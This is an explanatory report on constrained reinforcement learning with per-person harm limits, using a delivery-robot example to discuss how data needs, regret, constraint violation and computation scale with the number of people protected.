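# Constrained reinforcement learning with many constraints: how data needs, regret and computation grow with the number of people protected

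## Giving each person a separate limit: the model and the question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep one or more expected costs, such as power use, delay or harm, below fixed limits. The standard mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) gives as examples electricity grids, where the frequency must stay within tolerance, and radio transmitters, where average radiated power is capped. It adds that such systems can have many constraints, since every link has its own capacity and every data stream its own permitted delay.

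The number of constraints can grow much larger when each person has a separate limit. An agent whose actions affect ten thousand people, each with a personal ceiling on harm, must satisfy ten thousand constraints at once. Whether it can still learn to act well with a tolerable amount of data, lost reward and computing time depends on how fast these grow with the number of constraints.

### A delivery robot and its neighbours

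Suppose a delivery robot makes 10 trips a day in a large residential building with m residents, and must use one of 5 corridors on each trip. Each resident lives on one corridor, and every trip through it disturbs them once. No resident's expected number of disturbances may exceed 3 a day.

A Markov decision process models the robot's day. Before each trip, the robot is in one of S = 20 states. A state describes everything that matters for the robot's next choice, such as its location and load. The robot then chooses one of A = 5 actions, each a corridor to take. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, the action and the trip number. The day, called an episode, ends after H = 10 trips. Each trip earns a reward between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of taking each corridor for every trip number and state.

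A CMDP adds m costs, one per resident. The cost for resident i is 1 when the robot uses that resident's corridor and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected total cost for resident i is the average of that resident's total cost for the day over all the ways the day could go. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that keep every resident's expected total cost at or below 3. Because the limit applies to an average, a resident's total can exceed 3 on some days. For example, a policy that sent all ten trips down one corridor on three days out of ten, and none on the others, would keep that corridor's residents exactly at their limit.

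### One row per person

Ordinary Markov decision processes can be solved by backward induction. The planner starts from the last trip, finds the best action in each state, and works backwards. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) explain in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that this method can fail once there are constraints. In the robot example, whether the robot may use the fast corridor on trip 9 depends on how often it uses that corridor on other trips, including trips on days that turn out differently, because the limit applies to the average over all of them.

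The way round this is to stop choosing actions one at a time and choose frequencies. Let q(h, s, a) be the probability that on trip h the robot is in state s and takes corridor a. These numbers together form the policy's occupancy measure; summed over trips, they give the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. By linearity of expectation, the expected total of any reward or cost is a weighted sum of the q's. With r for the reward, c_i for the cost to resident i and b_i for that resident's limit, the whole planning problem becomes a linear program:

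- **Maximise** Σ q(h, s, a) · r(h, s, a), summed over all trips, states and corridors.
- **One row per resident:** Σ q(h, s, a) · c_i(h, s, a) ≤ b_i, for i = 1, …, m.
- **Flow:** for every state s and every trip after the first, the total probability of being in s equals the probability of arriving there from the previous trip.
- **Start:** on the first trip, the probabilities match the given starting distribution.
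- **Sign:** no q(h, s, a) is negative.

The flow and start rows guarantee that some policy produces these frequencies. Under that policy, the robot in state s on trip h takes corridor a with probability q(h, s, a) divided by the sum of q(h, s, ·) over all five corridors.

The robot's linear program has 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 unknowns and 10 × 20 = 200 flow and start rows, whatever the number of residents. Each resident adds one row, which requires the total frequency of trips through that resident's corridor to be at most 3, so the program has 201 rows for one resident and 10,200 for 10,000. Many papers instead use a model in which the process runs forever and a discount factor γ < 1 makes later rewards and costs count for less. The linear program has the same form in that model, and 1/(1 − γ) plays roughly the role of H.

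### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Suppose a trip through the first corridor earns 1 and a trip through any other earns ½. Without limits, the robot would use the first corridor all day and earn 10. With a limit of 3, it makes three trips there and spreads the other seven over the rest, earning 6.5, which a fixed timetable can achieve. If the limit is 2.5, a fixed timetable can use the first corridor only twice and earns 6. A robot that makes two trips there and tosses a coin to decide on a third earns 6.25 on average and meets the limit on average.

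The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a cleaner example with two states, in which only one step counts. In the left state, the agent can stay and receive nothing, or move right and receive +1 of the main reward and −1 of a second reward. In the right state, both rewards are +1. The constraint is that the expected total of the second reward must not fall below zero. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6. If it always moves from the left state, the second reward averages −0.2, which breaks the constraint. If it never moves, the main reward averages 0.4. If it moves with probability ⅔, the second reward averages exactly zero and the main reward averages 0.8, twice as much as when it never moves. As the probability of starting on the left falls towards one half, the loss from forbidding randomness approaches the full gap between the best policy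 and the worst.

*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that in discounted problems with m constraints, some optimal policy needs at most m more actions than a policy that never randomises. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) has a similar result for trials of fixed length. The bound follows from linear programming, where an optimum lies at a corner of the feasible region and the number of non-zero unknowns there cannot exceed the number of rows. Every state the robot can reach on a given trip uses at least one non-zero unknown, so only m are left for extra actions. For the robot, the bound stops mattering once m reaches 800, because 200 combinations of trip and state with four spare corridors each allow only 800 extra actions.

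Some designers will object to random decisions on principle, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concedes that such decisions raise problems of accountability and explanation. But banning them lowers the achievable reward and makes the problem harder to solve. Deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected.

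### Why not add the harms up?

A simpler design would replace the limits with a fixed charge for each disturbance, and the robot would maximise reward minus charges. In the example above, with one resident on the first corridor and a charge only for disturbing that person, a charge below ½ leaves all ten trips where they were and a charge above ½ removes them all. At exactly ½, every number of trips gives the same total, so maximising that total does not favour three. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that this problem is general. Even with ideal weights, the policy that solves the CMDP is only one of many that maximise the weighted sum, and some of the others may break the limits.

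*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) explains when fixed weights work. In a convex problem, the right weights make the constrained optimum a minimiser of the weighted sum, and the only one if the objective is strictly convex. A CMDP written in occupancy measures is convex but linear, so it is never strictly convex, which is why the ties occur. In non-convex problems, which are common in deep learning, a weighted sum can miss some of the best trade-offs, and finding good weights takes laborious tuning.

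Algorithms can get round the ties by adjusting the weights as they go, but the moral objection to a sum is harder to remove. Suppose one resident lives on the first corridor and 25 live on each of the other four, so that m = 101, and the robot minimises total disturbance. It will make all ten of its daily trips past the one resident, for a total of 10 disturbances a day. A limit of 3 a day for each person forces it to make seven of those trips along other corridors, which raises the total to 3 + 7 × 25 = 178. The limits make the sum much worse, but they spare one resident seven disturbances a day while each of the hundred others is disturbed 1.75 times a day on average, well within their own limits.

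Philosophers have debated this structure for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes T. M. Scanlon's theory, which compares objections one person at a time, so that no number of smaller complaints can outweigh one person's larger one. It links this to John Rawls's charge that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. Zhang (2024) explains in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that if we add up well-being, enough minor headaches can outweigh a life, which most people reject, but if we refuse to add at all, it is hard to explain why we should rescue two strangers rather than one. Zhang proposes counting the number of people in some conflicts but not in others.

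The same difficulty arises in work on AI side effects. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) add other agents' future returns to the agent's own reward, each weighted by a "caring coefficient". One variant gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the start. Even then, they note, the best policy might cause harm and do just enough good to offset it. Another variant counts only the worst-off of the other agents. This stops one agent's gain from offsetting another's harm, but a large enough reward for the task can still outweigh harm to the worst-off agent, because the two are still added together.

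A personal limit blocks both trades, but the robot isn't penalized for disturbance below the limit. And when the limits conflict, the CMDP has no solution, so it can't guide the robot's choice. This would happen if six swimmers on two rocks each had a right to a rescue boat that can reach only one rock. A designer who thinks the number of people affected should matter can add a penalty for total disturbance to the reward and keep the limits. The total then affects only the choice among policies that respect everyone's limit.

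### Learning the policy from data

So far the robot has known all the probabilities. In a learning problem, it has to estimate from observations how its actions change the state. Theorists measure the difficulty of this in two ways.

Sample complexity is the number of observations an algorithm needs before it can output a good policy. In the definition that HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues use, the policy's expected reward must come within ε of the optimum and every expected cost must exceed its limit by at most ε, all with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the robot's designer can be 95% confident that no resident's expected disturbance is above 3.1. The 95% covers all m residents together, which is a stronger promise than 95% for each of them separately. (A stricter version of the task allows no excess at all.)

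Regret is the reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy that satisfies all the constraints. If regret grows in proportion to √K, then a hundred times as many days bring ten times the total loss, and the average loss per day falls to a tenth. Efroni and colleagues point out that the loss on a single day can be negative, since a policy that breaks the limits may earn more than the best policy that satisfies them. Regret therefore means little without the constraint violation, which is the total excess over people's limits. Papers differ on whether quiet days can offset noisy ones in this total.

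The practical meaning of these measures depends on where the observations come from. The least restrictive source is a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies this setting. With such a simulator, the robot's engineers could query each corridor from each state as often as they liked without any resident hearing the robot. But this access may not exist. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues observe that the agent may be unable to reach some states until it follows a suitable policy, and that other states may be too unsafe to sample often.

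In online learning, the robot collects its data while working. It runs a policy for a day, observes the ten trips, updates its estimates and repeats. It sees only the states its own choices lead to, and its exploratory trips disturb real people, so regret and violation matter most in this setting.

The third source is an offline dataset, such as last year's delivery logs, which the learner cannot add to. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) measure how well such data covers a policy. They divide how often the policy visits each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data, and take the largest ratio. If the best policy would spend 20% of its trips on a combination that makes up 1% of the logs, the largest ratio is at least 20. If the logs never contain the combination, the ratio is infinite, and more records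 of the same kind will not help. Constraints make poor coverage a bigger problem for a common family of algorithms, which must estimate the costs of every intermediate policy they try, including policies the data barely covers. Ko and colleagues give a method that needs good coverage only of an optimal policy.

For a single limit, theory gives a fairly complete answer in the online case. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms, if slightly exceeding the limit is acceptable. No algorithm can do better in general, even without a constraint. For the robot, SAH³ is 100,000, so getting the error down to one disturbance and one unit of reward a day would take on the order of 100,000 days. That is the worst case over all environments of this size, and a building with predictable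 corridors should need far fewer.

Liu and colleagues leave multiple constraints to future research. Bounds that allow for m constraints depend on m in very different ways. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues prove a data requirement that grows only with the logarithm of m, while some of Efroni and colleagues' regret bounds contain √m or m. When m is 10,000, its natural logarithm is about 9 and its square root is 100. The robot has the same twenty states, five corridors and ten trips to learn about however many residents have their own limits. As that number grows from 1 to 10,000, what happens to the data the robot needs, the reward it loses, the disturbance it causes while learning and the computing time it takes?

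## What it means to keep within every person's limit

How fast data needs, regret and computation grow depends partly on what counts as keeping within a limit. A designer could promise each resident that the robot's final policy will keep within their limit, that every policy it tries while learning will, or that no actual day will bring more than three disturbances. Researchers have proved bounds for different promises, so a factor of m may mean different things in different bounds.

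### How exact the final policy must be

Theorists use the term relaxed feasibility for the task described earlier, which gives every limit an allowance of ε. Strict feasibility removes the allowance on the limits but keeps the one on the reward. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, state both versions for any number of constraints. In the relaxed version, the allowance on each person's limit stays at ε however many people there are.

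Even strict feasibility holds only with probability 1 − δ, because the data may be unrepresentative. To achieve it, an algorithm plans with a limit slightly below the real one. The robot might plan for 2.9 disturbances to be confident of staying at or below 3. This caution requires extra data, and Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid that requirement in general. Liu and colleagues use one algorithm for both the strict and relaxed versions, with the planning limit set slightly above the real one in the relaxed case.

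The method that Buckley and colleagues analyse produces a long list of policies and picks one at random. Its guarantee covers the average over the list. Suppose half the policies send five trips a day past a certain resident and half send one, for an average of three. If the building's manager draws a new policy every morning, the resident's long-run average is three trips a day. If the manager draws once and keeps the result, the resident has an even chance of getting five trips a day permanently. The definition of feasibility does not distinguish between these two uses.

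### Whether quiet days cancel noisy ones

Feasibility concerns the policy at the end of learning, but in online learning people are also affected by every policy the robot tries before then. Signed violation is the sum over all days of the expected cost minus the limit, so days below the limit offset days above it. Positive violation is the sum of only the amounts above the limit.

In the earlier example, a trip through the first corridor earns 1 and any other trip earns ½. The best policy within a limit of 3 earns 6.5 a day. Suppose that on Monday the robot makes five trips through the first corridor and earns 7.5, and on Tuesday it makes one and earns 5.5. The signed violation for a resident there is (5 − 3) + (1 − 3) = 0. The total reward is 13, twice the daily optimum, so the regret is also zero. By these measures the robot has performed perfectly, although on Monday it disturbed the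 resident two more times than the limit allows. The positive violation is 2 + 0 = 2. If the robot repeats this pattern for 100 days, the signed violation is still zero and the positive violation is 100.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) warn about this alternation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They call the signed measures weak and the positive ones strong. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) presents both kinds of violation. Their formulas sometimes differ only in the position of a bracket. Liu and colleagues sum over all the days and then replace a negative total with zero, so a day under the limit still cancels a day over it.

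The most popular algorithms naturally produce this alternation. They give each person's cost a weight, which they raise when the cost is above the limit and lower when it is below. In the corridor example, the robot's best response flips at a weight of ½, so an algorithm that responds fully to each new weight will keep jumping between ten trips and none. It can average three by making ten trips on three days out of ten, which adds 21 to the resident's positive violation every ten days. Müller and colleagues saw such swings in a simulation with five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint. A higher learning rate made the standard algorithm swing faster, but no learning rate made the swings die down.

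Whether it is acceptable to offset a breach on one day with better conditions on another depends on the harm. A resident might reasonably accept a noisy Monday in return for a quiet Tuesday. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm that a cautious dose for the next patient does not repair.

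### Adding up over people

With m people there are also m violations to combine. Suppose the robot exceeds every resident's limit by the same amount ε.

| Measure | Total when everyone is ε over | With m = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst person's violation | ε | 0.1 |
| Euclidean length (square root of the sum of squares) | √m · ε | 10 |
| Sum over people | m · ε | 1,000 |

The same algorithm can appear to need little data or an impractical amount, depending on how violations are measured. Suppose it needs data in proportion to 1/ε² to bring each person's error down to ε. A designer who wants the worst person's violation to be at most 0.1 can set ε = 0.1 whatever the number of residents, m. To bring the Euclidean length of the violations down to 0.1, the designer must set ε = 0.1/√m, which multiplies the data by m. To bring their sum down to 0.1, the designer must set ε = 0.1/m,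 which multiplies the data by m². With 10,000 residents, these factors are 10,000 and 100 million.

Only the worst person's violation fits the idea of a personal limit. In the sum, one resident who is 1,000 over counts the same as 10,000 residents who are each 0.1 over, which allows the trade-offs between people that the limits were supposed to rule out. The Euclidean length is a compromise, in which one resident who is 10 over counts the same as 10,000 who are each 0.1 over. It has little moral appeal, but it arises naturally in proofs about prices. Müller and colleagues, for example, track the squared distance between the current list of prices and the ideal one. A bound on the length or the sum also bounds the worst person's violation, but it may be far too pessimistic.

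It also matters whether we add up each person's violations before or after picking the worst. If the robot makes five trips a day through one corridor, a different one each day for five days, and keeps within the limit everywhere else, each resident's positive violation is 2, so the worst person's total is 2. Adding up the worst excess on each day instead gives 10. The online results below all use the worst person's total. Keeping it low protects individuals from repeated harm, but is less effective at limiting how often somebody is over the limit. If no person's total exceeds V, each person has at most V/ε days with an excess of ε or more, but the number of days on which at least one person has such an excess could be as high as m·V/ε. Müller and colleagues show that the share of such days shrinks to zero as learning goes on. This holds for any fixed m, but could take far longer with thousands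 of people.

### An average or every day

Even when the positive violation is zero, the robot can disturb a resident more than 3 times in a day, because the limit applies to an expected cost. Suppose that each morning the robot picks one of the five corridors at random and uses it for all ten trips. Each resident's expected number of disturbances is two a day, which is below 3, so all the measures above are zero. But every day the robot disturbs everyone on the chosen corridor ten times.

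If a limit keeps a resident's expected daily total at or below 3, the probability of a day with ten disturbances is at most 30%. If the robot keeps the same policy for long enough, the resident's average will settle at or below 3. But the limit doesn't guarantee a total of 3 or less on any given day, and a guest who stays for two nights may leave before the average settles.

If the limit must hold in every run, no one can be disturbed more than three times on any day. The robot could ensure this by counting its trips, since five corridors with three trips each allow 15 trips and it needs only ten. This stricter requirement can reduce reward: with a limit of 2.5, the robot can no longer toss a coin to decide whether to make a third trip, and it loses 0.25 a day. The robot must also remember how much of each allowance it has used, which can make planning much harder when there are thousands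 of separate allowances. In some environments, no policy can guarantee that the limit holds in every run. If each trip had a small chance of a forced detour, the robot could end up in the same corridor four times through bad luck.

Papers use the word "hard" in different ways. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) uses "hard constraint violation" for what this report calls positive violation. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses "hard" for a stronger requirement, that with high probability every episode's policy satisfies every limit. Even then, the limits apply to expected costs, as is clear from the method. The learner starts with a known safe policy. Before each episode, it chooses at random between that policy and a candidate that may be unsafe, with the probabilities set so that the combination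 stays within the limits.

Suppose a resident's limit is three expected disturbances a day, and the safe policy causes one expected disturbance a day while the candidate causes seven by a cautious estimate. The robot must then use the safe policy with probability (7 − 3)/(7 − 1) = ⅔, which gives an expected total of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 7 = 3. On about one day in three it runs the candidate, and the resident may hear it seven times, but this counts as zero violation because the limit applies to the expected total. With many people, the robot must use the highest safe-policy probability that any of them requires.

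### Methods that control positive violation

Without a known safe policy, some violation during learning is unavoidable, because the robot can only learn that an action is harmful by trying it. The aim is to make total positive violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes K, so that the average excess per episode goes to zero. Linear programming methods could already limit this growth to the rate √K, but they are slow on large problems. Efroni and colleagues left open whether the faster price-based methods could do the same.

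Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer. The swings arise from ties at the critical price, and their method breaks these ties by adding a small bonus for randomness in the policy and a small penalty on the squares of the prices. The altered problem has a single solution, and the algorithm converges to it, whereas the standard algorithm keeps swinging. These changes also shift the solution slightly from the true optimum, so the bonus and penalty must be smaller when K is larger. With several constraints, a policy close to the altered solution might still break one person's limit. Müller and colleagues therefore let prices rise higher than standard methods do, so that they can bound each person's violation.

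They prove that positive regret and the worst person's positive violation both grow no faster than K^0.93, times a factor polynomial in m. They assume that at least one policy meets all the limits with some slack. The bound is nearly linear in K, so the guaranteed averages per episode shrink very slowly. The more recent *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that this type of method can bring a policy's error down to ε in about ε⁻⁶ episodes, instead of about ε⁻¹⁴. For ε = 0.1, this reduces the number of episodes from 10¹⁴ to 10⁶, before other factors.

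*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduces the rate to √K with a cruder rule. Before each policy update, the algorithm sets each person's penalty to zero if an optimistic estimate puts them within their limit, and to (H + 1)/ρ otherwise, where ρ is the slack. In the robot's building, spreading the trips evenly gives everyone two disturbances, so the slack is 1 and the higher penalty is 11 per disturbance, more than enough to outweigh any reward from exceeding a limit. Because the penalties can change abruptly, the algorithm uses a policy-learning method built for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes.

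That method's regret grows with the range of the rewards it may face. If all m people could be at the high penalty at once, that range is proportional to m/ρ, so the regret bound contains the factor m/ρ. The bound on violation contains m but not ρ, because the high penalty on each unit of violation is also proportional to 1/ρ, and the two factors of 1/ρ cancel. The proof bounds the sum of everyone's violations at order m√K, which averages to order √K per person. The worst-person bound keeps the factor m because the proof does not rule out that one person suffers the whole total. Like Müller and colleagues, Stradi and colleagues assume positive slack, but their algorithm also needs the value of ρ as an input, which a designer who has not yet explored the building may not know.

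*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* applies a similar idea to problems with very many states but a linear structure. It updates the penalty weight using only the estimated amounts by which episodes exceed the limit, so safe episodes cannot offset harmful ones.

Zuo, Wang and He's algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens every person's limit by a safety margin that shrinks as learning proceeds. It reduces the swings with the same kind of bonus and penalty that Müller and colleagues use. If slack on one day can offset a violation on another, the margins only need to cover the errors in total. Positive violation does not allow this offsetting, so each day's margin has to cover that day's error. Zuo and colleagues therefore make the margin shrink in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the number of the day, which is no faster than the errors shrink. After an initial period, almost no further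 violation accumulates, but this caution makes regret grow as K^(5/6).

| Method | Growth of positive regret | Growth of worst person's positive violation | Days needed to halve the bound on average daily regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | about 16,000 times as many |
| Stradi and colleagues | (m/ρ)·√K | m·√K | 4 times as many |
| Zuo and colleagues (FlexDOME) | K^(5/6) | nearly constant | 64 times as many |

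"Nearly constant" refers only to growth with K, and the constant can be enormous. The tightened limits may be impossible to meet in the initial period, so the proof allows for the largest possible violation on each day of it. The bound on the length of this period contains (H³·C)³, where C depends on m, S, A and H. For the robot, H³ is 1,000, so this term is a billion days multiplied by C³. Zuo and colleagues assume that a policy with slack exists, but the learner need not know it in advance. In their experiments, with 20 states, five actions and five steps, daily violation stayed close to zero, and reward was slightly lower than the best rival's. But they had scaled the margin down by a factor of 100,000 because the theoretical one was too cautious. Their experiments had a single constraint, as did those of Müller and colleagues, so they provide no evidence about thousands of people.

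### Protecting some people more than others

All these methods give every person the same kind of guarantee. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, ask whether a designer can favour some costs over others. They study a process that never resets, and measure regret separately for the reward and for each of the m costs. The regret for a cost is the total incurred minus the total the limit allows, so it can be negative. Their basic algorithm gives all m + 1 regrets the same bound, about T^(2/3) after T steps.

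To give certain costs more protection, the designer tightens their limits. If the limit on cost i falls by d_i per step, the bound on its total over T steps falls by d_i·T. The bound on lost reward rises by the largest d_i times T, multiplied by the range of the reward and divided by the remaining slack. Because only the largest tightening appears, giving 10,000 people an extra margin raises this bound no more than giving it to one person, provided the slack is the same. The slack may be smaller with more people, because a policy that keeps well within one person's limit may leave no room under the limits of others.

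Choosing the margins is ordinary engineering when the costs are battery power and delay, but when the costs fall on people, it decides who gets extra protection while the robot is still learning. In the earlier example, the building has one resident on the first corridor and 25 on each of the other four. If the designer lowers the single resident's limit from 3 to 2.5, the robot moves half a trip a day to the other corridors. That spares one person half a disturbance a day and adds 12.5 among the hundred others, and the reward falls by 0.25. Everyone is still within their limit, but the designer has given one person a buffer by using up some of the others' remaining allowance.

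Singh and colleagues also prove a lower bound that limits such favours. For any learning algorithm, there is an environment where the lost reward plus the sum of the cost accounts, each multiplied by its optimal Lagrange multiplier, is at least a constant times √T. Once this total is at the lower bound, lowering the account of one person with a positive multiplier must raise the lost reward or another such person's account. People whose limits do not restrict the best policy have a multiplier of zero, so their accounts do not enter the total. Because the algorithm's guarantee is T^(2/3) and the lower bound is √T, a better algorithm might still improve every account at once.

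## Estimating many people's costs from the same data

Suppose the robot's designer wants 95% confidence that no resident's expected disturbance is more than 0.1 above the limit. With 10,000 residents, all 10,000 estimates must be accurate at once. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong, 500 would be wrong on average. The designer therefore needs more data than for one resident, but only a little more if each day's data contains information about everyone.

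### The union bound

Suppose the robot follows one fixed policy for n days and logs which corridors it uses. Because the designer knows who lives where, they can compute every resident's total for each day from the log. The designer then estimates each resident's expected daily total by averaging that resident's totals over the n days.

Each daily total lies between 0 and H = 10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, says that the probability of an error above ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²/H²). The designer can then extend the guarantee to everyone in three steps:

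1. Divide the total failure probability δ equally, so that each resident's estimate may fail with probability δ/m.
2. Add up the failures. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This fact is called the union bound. Here the sum is m · δ/m = δ.
3. Set Hoeffding's expression equal to δ/m and solve for n. The result is n = (H²/2ε²) · log(2m/δ), where log is the natural logarithm.

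With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 18,000 days for one resident and 64,000 for 10,000 residents. Each tenfold increase in the number of residents adds 11,500 days.

The union bound holds whether or not the estimates are independent. It is exact if no two estimates fail together, but overstates the chance of at least one failure if they often do. In this building, residents of the same corridor have identical averages, so the designer needs to get only five estimates right.

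The logarithm comes from the exponential in Hoeffding's inequality. Each extra day multiplies the bound on the failure probability by the same factor, so reducing the bound by a factor of 10,000 takes a fixed number of extra days. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance, and its bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Combined with the union bound, it gives 50,000 days for one resident and 500 million for 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality applies because no day can bring more than ten disturbances. If the costs included a rare harm a thousand times worse than a disturbance, the range would be a thousand times wider and the formula would give a million times as many days.

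The calculation also relies on shared observations. If the designer could learn about disturbance only by asking one resident a day, they would need 64,000 days of answers from each resident, or about 640 million days in total. The total would still include the logarithm, but multiplied by m.

### From one policy to every policy

So far the designer has chosen the policy before seeing the data, but a learning algorithm chooses it afterwards and tends to favour policies whose estimated costs happen to be too low. Its estimates must therefore be accurate for every policy it might choose.

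The robot can pick any of five corridors in each of 200 combinations of trip and state, so it has 5²⁰⁰ policies that never randomise. Suppose the designer could use one set of records to evaluate all these policies, and applied the union bound to every pair of a resident and a policy. The logarithm would be about 326 for one resident and 335 for 10,000. The policies contribute 322 in both cases, so adding 9,999 residents raises the total by only 3%.

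Running one policy does not show what other policies would have done, so the designer usually estimates the transition probabilities, meaning the probability of each next state after each state and action. With accurate estimates, the designer can predict the costs of any policy. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues take this approach and assume that the transition probabilities are the same on every trip. For the robot, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate, however many people live in the building.

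### Planning with a set of possible models

The first algorithm uses a simulator to sample every state-action pair n times. It estimates the probability of moving to each next state as the share of that pair's samples that ended there.

The CMDP built from these estimates may have no solution even if the real one does. Suppose closed doors sometimes force the robot to detour through the first corridor, and it can barely stay within the limit there. If doors are closed slightly more often in the sample than in reality, no policy will appear to satisfy the limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem because, without constraints, every estimated model has an optimal policy.

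HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues therefore keep a set of models. They put a confidence interval around each estimated probability and include every model whose probabilities all lie in their intervals. With n samples, the width of an interval is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and it is smaller for probabilities near 0 or 1. With high probability the set contains the true model, so at least one model in it has a solution. The algorithm chooses a policy and a model together to maximise reward while satisfying every limit in the chosen model.

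This is a search over two unknowns that multiply each other, because the probability of moving from s to s′ on a given trip is the policy's frequency of the pair (s, a) times the model's transition probability. The extended linear program avoids the product by treating it as a single unknown, q(h, s, a, s′), the probability that on trip h the robot is in s, takes corridor a and arrives in s′. Each confidence interval then becomes two linear rows:

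- q(h, s, a, s′) ≤ (estimate + width) · Σ q(h, s, a, ·)
- q(h, s, a, s′) ≥ (estimate − width) · Σ q(h, s, a, ·)

The sum runs over all next states. For the robot, this raises the number of unknowns from 1,000 to 20,000 and adds 40,000 rows, but each resident still adds only one row.

The method is optimistic, so it resolves uncertainty in favour of earning reward. If the data leave it unclear whether a policy causes 2.95 or 3.05 disturbances, the algorithm may choose a model in which the policy causes 2.95. This is reasonable because it keeps the problem solvable, but the residents bear the risk of error. The method guarantees only that their expected disturbance will exceed the limit by at most ε.

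### What the bound says for 10,000 people

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues prove that the following number of samples is enough for relaxed feasibility with probability at least 1 − δ:

(256/ε²) · S² · A · H³ · log(12(m + 2)SAH/δ)

The number of people appears only inside the logarithm. The theorem requires ε to be below (2/9)·√(H/S), which is about 0.157 for the robot. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the part before the logarithm is 51.2 billion.

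| Number of people, m | Logarithm | Samples | Compared with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 690 billion | 1 |
| 100 | 17.0 | 870 billion | 1.26 times |
| 10,000 | 21.6 | 1.1 trillion | 1.60 times |
| 8 billion | 35.2 | 1.8 trillion | 2.61 times |

Going from one person to 10,000 raises the bound by 60%. Giving everyone on Earth a separate limit would raise it by a factor of 2.6.

The totals are useless as predictions. At ten trips a day, the robot would need 190 million years to collect 690 billion samples. The bound has to hold for the worst environment of a given size, and each inequality in its proof can make it looser. In the paper's simulations, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' algorithms reached the optimum within runs of 5,000 to 12,000 samples, on grids of 9 and 25 squares with four actions. For the smaller grid, the formula gives six billion samples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05,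 even if an episode lasts only four steps. Each simulation had a single constraint, so they don't test how data needs grow with m.

They also give an online algorithm, which rebuilds the set of models and solves the extended linear program again before each episode. Its policy is worse than the ε guarantee in at most about S²AH²/ε² · log((m + 1)/δ) episodes, ignoring other logarithms. For the robot, S²AH²/ε² is 20 million. The theorem does not restrict when these episodes occur or how far over the limit they go. In the simulations, the online algorithm did better than the one with a simulator, although it used fewer samples. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues suggest this is because it takes its samples from the states and actions that matter.

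In both cases, the logarithm of m comes from a union bound over the reward and all the costs. When the costs are known, the proof doesn't need this union bound. Once all 2,000 confidence intervals contain the true probabilities, the model's predictions are accurate for any cost function with values between 0 and 1, so adding people doesn't increase the probability of failure. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a theorem of this kind that covers any number of reward functions, but the amount of data it requires grows with S².

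### When the costs are noisy

If the designer knows where everyone lives but not how much each trip disturbs them, each resident has an unknown average cost for each of the 100 state-action pairs. With 10,000 residents, that makes a million unknown averages, compared with 2,000 transition probabilities.

*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) studies a similar problem with rewards instead of costs. A learner explores without seeing any rewards and is then given m tasks. For each task, it receives a noisy reward for every step it recorded and must find a policy within ε of that task's optimum. Zhang, Ma and Singla give an algorithm that needs at most about log(m)·H⁵SA/ε² episodes. They prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of log(m)·H²SA/ε² episodes in the worst case, so the log(m) factor is unavoidable.

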